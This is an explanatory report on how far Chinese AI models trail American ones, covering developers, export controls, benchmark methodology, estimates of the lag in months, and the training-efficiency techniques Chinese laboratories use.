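# China's AI progress and the prospects for international cooperation

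## Who are the main actors, and what is being compared?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The American companies long had a comfortable lead, but the German broadcaster DW reported in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that China had narrowed the gap from as much as five years to a few months. Both governments now treat AI as a matter of national security, and each limits what the other can buy. AI also poses dangers to both countries that neither can fully manage alone, so the question of cooperation keeps coming up.

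### Models, tests and controls

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models lose that status quickly. In July 2026, the news site Axios described Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, as having been at the frontier only weeks before (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

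The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that Axios was reporting on, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Many users therefore rent such a model from a hosting company of their choice, which need not be Chinese. Open-weight models can also come with conditions. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reserves "fully open" for models under a recognised open-source licence, such as Apache or MIT. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

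People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or licensed hosts. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model, raise the price or cut off a whole country. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this with copies people have already downloaded.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models, and the choice of tasks can greatly affect how large the gap between two models appears. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports the results of a US government test of a leading Chinese model. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of very hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public questions can also end up in training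 data, which is one reason evaluators keep some of theirs private.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb for the main phase of training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text and active parameters are those the model uses for each token. (Many large models use only a small part of themselves at a time.) With 70 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the result is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Further training on practical tasks comes on top of that, and its share can be large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents that model as Kimi K3 with much more of this later training. Two developers with equal compute can still end up with unequal models, because one of them has better methods. The usual name for how much capability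 a developer gets from a given amount of compute is algorithmic efficiency.

Export controls are legal limits on selling or sending goods, software or services abroad. Typically a government lists certain goods or foreign buyers, and exporters then need a licence for each sale. Governments seldom ban sales outright. The United States has used such rules since October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence.

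### The developers

Five Chinese companies matter most here.

- **DeepSeek**, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and has published the weights of its main models. It may become more selective. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a new company framework that includes restrictions on opening weights.
- **Moonshot AI**, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It publishes weights too, but not on the first day: it scheduled those of its last two flagships for 11 and 12 days after launch.
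- **Z.ai**, until recently Zhipu AI, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University. It publishes the weights of its GLM models and is on the American Entity List.
- **Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud company, has a Qwen team that publishes many small and medium-sized models and decides case by case about the largest.
- **ByteDance**, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. It has generally kept its best models closed and published some smaller ones.

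Other Chinese developers include Tencent and Xiaomi. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from late 2025, already noted a growing number of Chinese companies working at the domestic frontier.

The main American counterparts to China's AI developers are OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). xAI and Meta also develop models. The leading three keep their best models closed. American companies publish the weights of some models, but the House committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

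Sources disagree about why Chinese companies chose instead to publish their models' weights. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist whom DW interviewed, gives a commercial reason, which is that programmers around the world can then help test and improve the models. The House committees see a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Both explanations can be true, but neither guarantees that Chinese AI will stay open, as Alibaba's record illustrates.

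Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, with closed weights, and Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasted this with the preceding Qwen flagships. Alibaba had returned to its earlier practice, since Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first Max model whose weights it had published, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). It still plans to publish the smaller Qwen4 models, according to TMTPost's Chinese news item *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

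### A short chronology

In July 2017 the State Council issued a national plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. For years few outsiders thought Chinese language models could match American ones, until DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step before answering. A week after its release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April 2026, and American government testers placed the preview about eight months behind the frontier. The general release of V4 Pro followed on 13 August. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, on the eve of China's main AI conference in Shanghai. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed in early November that the weights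 were public. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

### The public bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. It now appears as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The tests of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models were published under the name CAISI.

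Many comparisons between the two countries rest on CAISI's numbers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks evaluating American and "adversary" systems and searching foreign models for hidden backdoors. It also lists defending American companies against foreign regulation and working for US dominance of international standards, so the centre has a stake in the competition it measures. This doesn't make its measurements wrong. For the V4 test, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance and published the scores, including several on which the Chinese model did well.

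Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its work is similar to that of the American centre, and the two sometimes collaborate. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights.

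The Commerce Department also runs the export controls and the Entity List. The Treasury's main tool is sanctions, which can bar Americans from all dealings with a company. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged intellectual property theft through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

In China, the Ministry of Commerce administers export controls and responds to American trade measures. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents the country in talks with other governments. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the domestic internet, and companies must register chatbots with it and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public.

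### What "fragmented" can mean

People often describe the world of AI as fragmenting, and they may have any of several things in mind.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that Beijing and Washington have each restricted the other's access to essential parts of the AI supply chain. That supply chain has split much further for chips than for models. The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, and they questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. President Trump has threatened to block Chinese models, but this would be harder than stopping chip shipments because anyone can download a model file and rename it.

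Rules split when the same model must meet different legal demands in different places. Chinese law requires the registration just described. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. In the United States, CAISI's testing is formally voluntary, under agreements such as those NIST announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

States belong to different international AI bodies. The United States convened a network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and China was not among the founding members. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was established in Shanghai in July 2026.

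These divisions don't have to rise and fall together. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons even though they led opposing alliances and sold each other little advanced technology. Similarly, a divided chip market doesn't by itself rule out a common safety rule, and the market could stay divided after such a rule was adopted.

### Quality, use and computing power

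Claims that China is "catching up" or "still behind" tend not to distinguish between how good its models are, how widely people use them, and how much computing power the country has. China's position can differ on each of these.

Benchmarks measure quality but are a poor guide to how widely a model is used. In NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI judged DeepSeek's models worse than American ones on performance, cost and security, but also reported that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. A customer may only need a model that is good enough. Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers a small edge in quality isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times as much. The principle is sound, but the multiple looks too high for the newest models. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1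 Pro* that the model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Use is also the hardest of the three to measure. A company with a closed model knows how many requests it serves, but nobody tracks what people do with downloaded weights. One download may represent a casual experiment or a product with millions of users.

Computing power limits how many large models a country's companies can train, how many experiments they can run, and how many customers they can serve. JPMorganChase still puts the United States ahead in computing power, and describes it as betting on having the best models while China bets on spreading adequate models through its whole economy and abroad. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, so even a good count of the chips inside China would not show how much they can use. A laboratory with fewer chips can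 partly compensate through better methods or distillation, so a narrow gap in model quality is poor evidence of a narrow gap in computing power.

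## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models one to eight months behind the best American ones. On one public index, the leading Chinese model was about three months behind at the start of December. The gap tends to be wider on tests whose questions developers can't see in advance. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about which tests matter, but a good deal of the difference comes from how they count the months.

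### From a score to a number of months

A capability lag is the time between one model reaching a score and a later model from the other group matching it. Measuring it takes a single score per model, although different models have often taken different tests. CAISI borrows a solution from exam marking called Item Response Theory. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, from one large table of successes and failures, so a model doesn't lose out for having taken harder tests. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

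p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI reports ability on a stretched scale, on which 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). For any two models,

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400).

If the stronger of two models has an even chance of solving each task on a test, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points lower has a tenth of those odds, 1 to 10, and solves about 9% of the tasks. On an easier test where the stronger model solves 99% of the tasks, the weaker one again has a tenth of the odds but solves about 91%. The same difference in ability looks much larger on the first test than on the second, so a benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it.

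For DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST published a score of 800 points, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, each with a margin of 28. The difference of 460 points gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds on any one task. (Percentages over a whole benchmark differ by less than that suggests, because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does.)

The last step is to plot scores against release dates and find when the best American score passed the Chinese model's. For V4 Pro, the closest match was GPT-5, released in August 2025, more than eight months before DeepSeek's preview. The best American score rose roughly 460 points in that time, or about 55 a month, so a 28-point margin of error amounts to only about half a month. The choice of tests is a much larger source of uncertainty.

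Capabilities advance in jumps as new models are released, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American one exactly. An evaluator can compare it with the next American model above it, which makes the lag look short, or the next one below, which makes it look long. Evaluators can instead fit a trend line to each country's leading models and measure the time between the lines at the same level of capability. CAISI fits a straight line for each country to the models that set a national record. It starts with OpenAI's o1 because that was the first frontier model to reason at length before answering.

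### What the estimates found

CAISI's first two assessments of Chinese models did not estimate the lag in months. In September 2025 it tested DeepSeek's models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. In December CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than V3.1. The scores NIST published for Kimi were very uneven. It scored 93% on one set of maths competition problems, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but only 40% on a hacking benchmark, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

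The eight-month figure for V4 Pro, from May 2026, combined 16 benchmarks in five domains and gave each domain equal weight. It covers only V4 Pro, which may not have been China's best model that week. On an index run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, V4 Pro scored 52, while two other new Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and one from Xiaomi, scored 54. GPT-5.5 led with 60 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026).

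In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, used benchmarks the firm chose itself and found the same lag, with GLM-5.2 passing GPT-5.2's score six months after GPT-5.2's release. A government laboratory and a commercial newsletter have little reason to make the same mistakes, so this is one of the more reliable estimates available.

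The research group Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using a method related to CAISI's. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American companies built every model at the frontier of this index. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a four-month lag for January to May 2026. For each day, they identified the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available. This standard is lenient, because they refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of the refits.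 When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points on the index, and it estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The same data therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on a choice of method that most readers don't see.

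Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models had largely closed, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in mid-April. About two weeks later, CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month lag. Both findings can be true, because scores can converge on tests that both sides have nearly mastered while a lag of many months persists on harder ones. On one set of maths problems in CAISI's own test, for example, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 tied at 96%.

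### Kimi K3

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off the most heated argument over the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on its Intelligence Index, with 57 points, behind the same two American models.

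The most careful reply, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), measures the lag in several ways. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 fell between Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Fable 5, then 37 days old. In preliminary results on Epoch's index, it fell between two OpenAI models from February and March. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also estimates the lag, using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives an overall judgement.

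| Estimate for Kimi K3 | How the lag was counted | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Intelligence Index | nearest American models above and below, at launch | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01, Intelligence Index | trend lines | 2.9 |
| Raschka, Progress Index | first closed model to match it, when the weights came out | 3.1 |
| scaling01, Epoch's index | nearest American models above and below, at launch | 4.4–5.3 |
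| scaling01, Epoch's index | trend lines | 6.1 |
| Mowshowitz | judgement | at least 4, probably 6 |

So estimates of how far behind a single model is vary fivefold. SPAR (2026) found roughly the same spread across metrics in an analysis of 447 models, with data up to March.

The lower estimates come from the Intelligence Index, which is weighted towards what Kimi K3 does best. By scaling01's count, tests of AI agents and short programming problems made up 58% of the index at the time. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Someone choosing a programming assistant could reasonably care more about the Intelligence Index. Epoch's wider mix of tests is the better guide to how far China's best models are behind overall, and it puts the gap for Kimi K3 at four to six months.

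### Which day to count from

The measured lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor, depends heavily on the date used. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, and the first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, around 1 September. Moonshot opened its own service for Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days later, on 23 October. It published the weights on 4 November, which makes the lag 64 days. On 3 December Raschka put the lag at 93 days, though the model had not changed in the meantime.

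These figures measure different things. A company that wanted to pay Moonshot for access waited 52 days longer than a customer of Anthropic, and one that wanted to run its own copy waited 64 days longer. The 93-day figure is the age of the best Chinese offering, and it grows by one every day until a Chinese laboratory releases something better. The lag falls with each such release and then grows again. Raschka measures it on release days, when it is lowest, while Epoch averages it over every day and so gets a higher figure. The difference between Kimi's 64 days and Epoch's four months therefore doesn't show that the gap has halved.

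Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing on the Intelligence Index also seemed to slip during the autumn. Willison reported that it scored 55 at launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. By mid-November, *Kimi*, Artificial Analysis' page on Moonshot's models, listed its score as 46.

Most of that drop comes from a change in the index. Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 with version 5 within about ten days of Kimi's launch. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the new version's nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so Raschka (2026) lists them separately in an online gallery of models. Kimi K3's score had also fallen between versions, from 57 in July to 44 on a later one, where Artificial Analysis'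 *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* put it 7 points behind Opus 5.

But Kimi lost some ground because Anthropic released a stronger model. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

### Can the tests be trusted?

Even if the exact questions stay out of the training data, a developer can train a model on close imitations of them, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason, so its four-month estimate may be too short. Kimi K3, for example, scored higher than Fable 5 on the set of benchmarks used by Cloutier and colleagues, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

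DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. The evidence suggests that the difference between that and CAISI's eight months comes from DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks rather than dishonest reporting. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure on GPQA-Diamond, the one benchmark it used as a check. SPAR, which compared self-reported scores with independent ones, found developers' figures about 5 percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. Moonshot also chose its benchmarks for Kimi K3. Of the 35 it published, scaling01 counted 24 on vision or agent tasks and none on serious mathematics.

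A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* noticed that two of the widest gaps for V4 Pro were on private benchmarks built by CAISI. The commenter thought the more likely explanation was that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but a less charitable reader could say that American models do best on tests only the American government can run.

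This is a fair worry about PortBench, the software-porting test, because outsiders can't rerun it, but it applies much less to the other results. CAISI describes the other benchmark, a collection of hacking challenges, as public. Government bias also can't easily explain V4 Pro's result on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test whose private questions come from the independent ARC Prize Foundation. V4 Pro scored 46% on it, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5.

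Chinese models can also do well on private tests. Kimi K3 took first place on AutomationBench-AA, which has a private test set and measures how well models carry out office workflows across several business applications. Artificial Analysis has been adding private test sets since its September update "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the same update, it dropped GPQA-Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it.

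Test settings can noticeably affect scores. CAISI ran the maths problems for GLM-5.2 with a custom prompt from Z.ai, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. That is a big change near the top of the scale, where a drop from 98% to 90% cuts the odds of success more than fivefold. CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but the versions ordinary customers use will sometimes refuse requests that CAISI's versions answered.

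Benchmarks also differ in how long they let a model work. CAISI limits each attempt at PortBench to a million "weighted tokens", which count output in full and input at a small fraction. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on a test of long office projects, Kimi K3 produced 120,000 tokens per task and took about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5. Mowshowitz objects that all of Kimi K3's published scores come from its highest effort setting. Tests with generous limits measure what a model can do regardless of how much work it needs, while tests with tight limits measure what it can do with a given amount. Chinese models will probably look closer to the frontier under generous limits as long as they need more tokens to reach the same answer.

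### What public releases leave out

All these estimates date American capability from the day a model became available to at least some customers, but the laboratories have their models earlier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview, a more capable relative of Fable 5, from 24 February 2026, and selected partners got it on 7 April. The public got Fable 5 in June. Dating that level of capability from February instead of June adds three and a half months to any lag measured against it.

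This matters a great deal to a government that wants to know what its rivals could do in secret, but less for the trend, because such delays are not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, compared with perhaps 114 days between the end of Mythos' training and Fable's release. Chinese laboratories also hold back finished models, for an unknown time, so the true lag exceeds the public one only by the difference between the two countries' delays. American companies probably test for longer before release, and scaling01 guesses that this could add another month to the lag.

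Raschka's figures and Epoch's comparison of open and closed models leave out closed Chinese models. This made little difference in the spring of 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored 150.2 on Epoch's index, slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. The omission could matter more now that Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private. If that model turns out to be better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's actual lag in December was shorter than 93 days.

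Not all open-weight models are Chinese, either. The best American one in December was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka placed 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far back as Kimi. Meta's Llama 3.1, also American, was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, so a short open-weight lag that year is weak evidence of how close Chinese models were to the frontier.

### Is the gap closing?

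Chinese models have improved very quickly, but so have American ones, so China's fast progress doesn't by itself mean the gap is narrowing. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting around April 2024.

When the frontier moves faster, each month of lag also means a larger gap in capability. That gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the leader's rate of improvement. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points, while at half that speed it would have been about 4. Mowshowitz, who thinks the lag shrank with Kimi K3, adds that "the months are denser now". A country's lag can therefore hold steady in months while its models fall further behind in capability.

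Several sources do report that the lag in months is shrinking. UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with an American breakthrough, and found that open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. In the era of reasoning models, which began with o1 in September 2024, they took eight and a half months to match the first closed model. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in under five months. But catch-up time measures how fast others copy a given breakthrough, and the frontier keeps moving while they do so. If everyone works twice as fast, catch-up time halves even though the followers are no closer in capability.

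Epoch AI's data, by contrast, show open models falling further behind. Its earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The figures for early 2026 were four months and 8 points.

Epoch's published scores allow a rough estimate of how many months each Chinese model trailed the first American model to score at least as high. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, reached a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed almost seven months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind in April, and Kimi K3 was between four and five months behind in July. The lag in months therefore shrank, but the gap in points to the best American model did not clearly narrow. It was about 5 points when Kimi K2 Thinking came out, 6 for Kimi K2.6, and between 4 and 5 for Kimi K3, when the best American model was Fable 5. Every score has a margin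 of error of several points, so the gap was essentially flat. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

Extrapolation gives different results depending on the index. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch's index the lines never cross. The same analyst expected a Chinese model to reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, give or take a few months. That date may prove too late, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview, on the Progress Index by the autumn of 2026. However, the Progress Index is not the one used for the forecast, and it is more favourable to Moonshot's models.

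The data suggest that the lag is perhaps two or three months shorter than in late 2025. They don't show that China has caught up, or whether the gap in capability has shrunk at all. CAISI's last general assessment, of GLM-5.2, predates Kimi K3 and its successor, and its joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI covered only hacking, as NIST reported. A general test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on private tasks would help answer the question more than another public leaderboard would.

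## What lets Chinese laboratories keep up?

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier even though American companies have more computing power. This is probably mainly because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls fast, so a laboratory that reaches that level later needs much less than the first one did. Skilled engineering and training on the outputs of American models (distillation) both help Chinese companies take advantage of this. People disagree sharply about how much distillation contributes. The answer matters for policy because the US government can try to block distillation but has little influence over the quality of Chinese engineering.

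### Cheaper methods

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They then measured how fast b rose among frontier models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

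At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. For a lag of any length,

compute saved = 6^(months / 12).

Over the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3.3, so a laboratory that knows the current methods can match the frontier of eight months ago with less than a third of the compute. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model three to six months behind on reasoning, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. These figures assume that the leaders' training runs stay the same size. If the runs also doubled in size every year, the frontier would advance twelvefold a year in effective compute, and a follower could stay eight months behind with about a fifth of the leader's compute.

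The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the three generations of Meta's Llama models ranged from no gain to fiftyfold a year, so the factor for eight months could be anywhere from 1 to 14. The model also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. A follower with a much smaller budget would then gain less from copying them.

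Anthropic has since supplied evidence from inside a leading laboratory. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that the count includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

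DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters. Using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, the main phase took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's ceiling. Later training adds to DeepSeek's total, and many Claude models were well under the ceiling. So most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times V4 Pro's training compute, and perhaps much less.

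Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories find better methods by running experiments. Followers need less compute for this, since they can skip many of the experiments that failed. But the leaders usually benefit from better methods first. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Falling costs let Chinese companies reach last year's frontier cheaply, but aren't enough on their own to help anyone reach the current one.

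Many of the recent gains also came after the main phase of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) that were almost equally good at predicting text after that phase, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A laboratory can therefore make real progress without building a new giant model, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro in about three months.

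### Engineering with fewer chips

DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their models in enough detail to show where they save compute. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most layers contain many small networks ("experts") and a router picks a few of them for each token. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, each such layer has 896 experts, and the router picks 16. Two more experts run on every token to handle work common to nearly all text.

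| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

If Kimi K3 used all its parameters on every token, each token would require about 27 times as much arithmetic. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters could match K3's quality with fewer of them. Still, the notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) report that Moonshot's researchers found that adding experts steadily improved a model's predictions for the same compute.

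The design also has drawbacks. Every expert has to be held in some chip's memory even when idle, and the chips must constantly pass data to each other. If the router sends too much data to a few experts, the chips holding them become a bottleneck while the others wait. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes two changes Moonshot made to address these problems. Moonshot halved the width of the data that passes through the experts. It also replaced DeepSeek's load-balancing method, which adjusts the router by a fixed step each time, with one that calculates the needed correction directly.

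Both companies also made attention more efficient. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. In the standard design, the model stores a record of every earlier token and uses all of these records to process each new token, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek V4 merges the records of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge a few records at a time and use only the most relevant merged records, while others merge many at a time and use all the merged records. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for these records.

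Kimi K3 replaces the token-by-token records with a single running summary of fixed size in 69 of its 93 attention layers. A summary loses detail, so the other 24 layers keep a compressed record of every token. A million-token text takes up about 28 gigabytes of memory instead of the 107 it would need if all 93 layers kept records. The design uses more memory on texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, but it saves memory on long tasks such as programming projects. Moonshot used the savings to train K3 on such tasks, having it act as an agent in 51 million small virtual computers.

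A simpler way to save memory and computation is to use less precise numbers. A model's weights traditionally take up 16 bits each. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and both V4 and Kimi K3 store their experts' weights in 4 bits. Rounding can degrade a model, so the developers rounded the weights during later training to let the models adapt. Kimi K3 needs about half the memory it would at 8 bits per parameter. For now the 4-bit format mostly saves memory, because current chips do the arithmetic no faster than with 8-bit numbers, according to DeepSeek.

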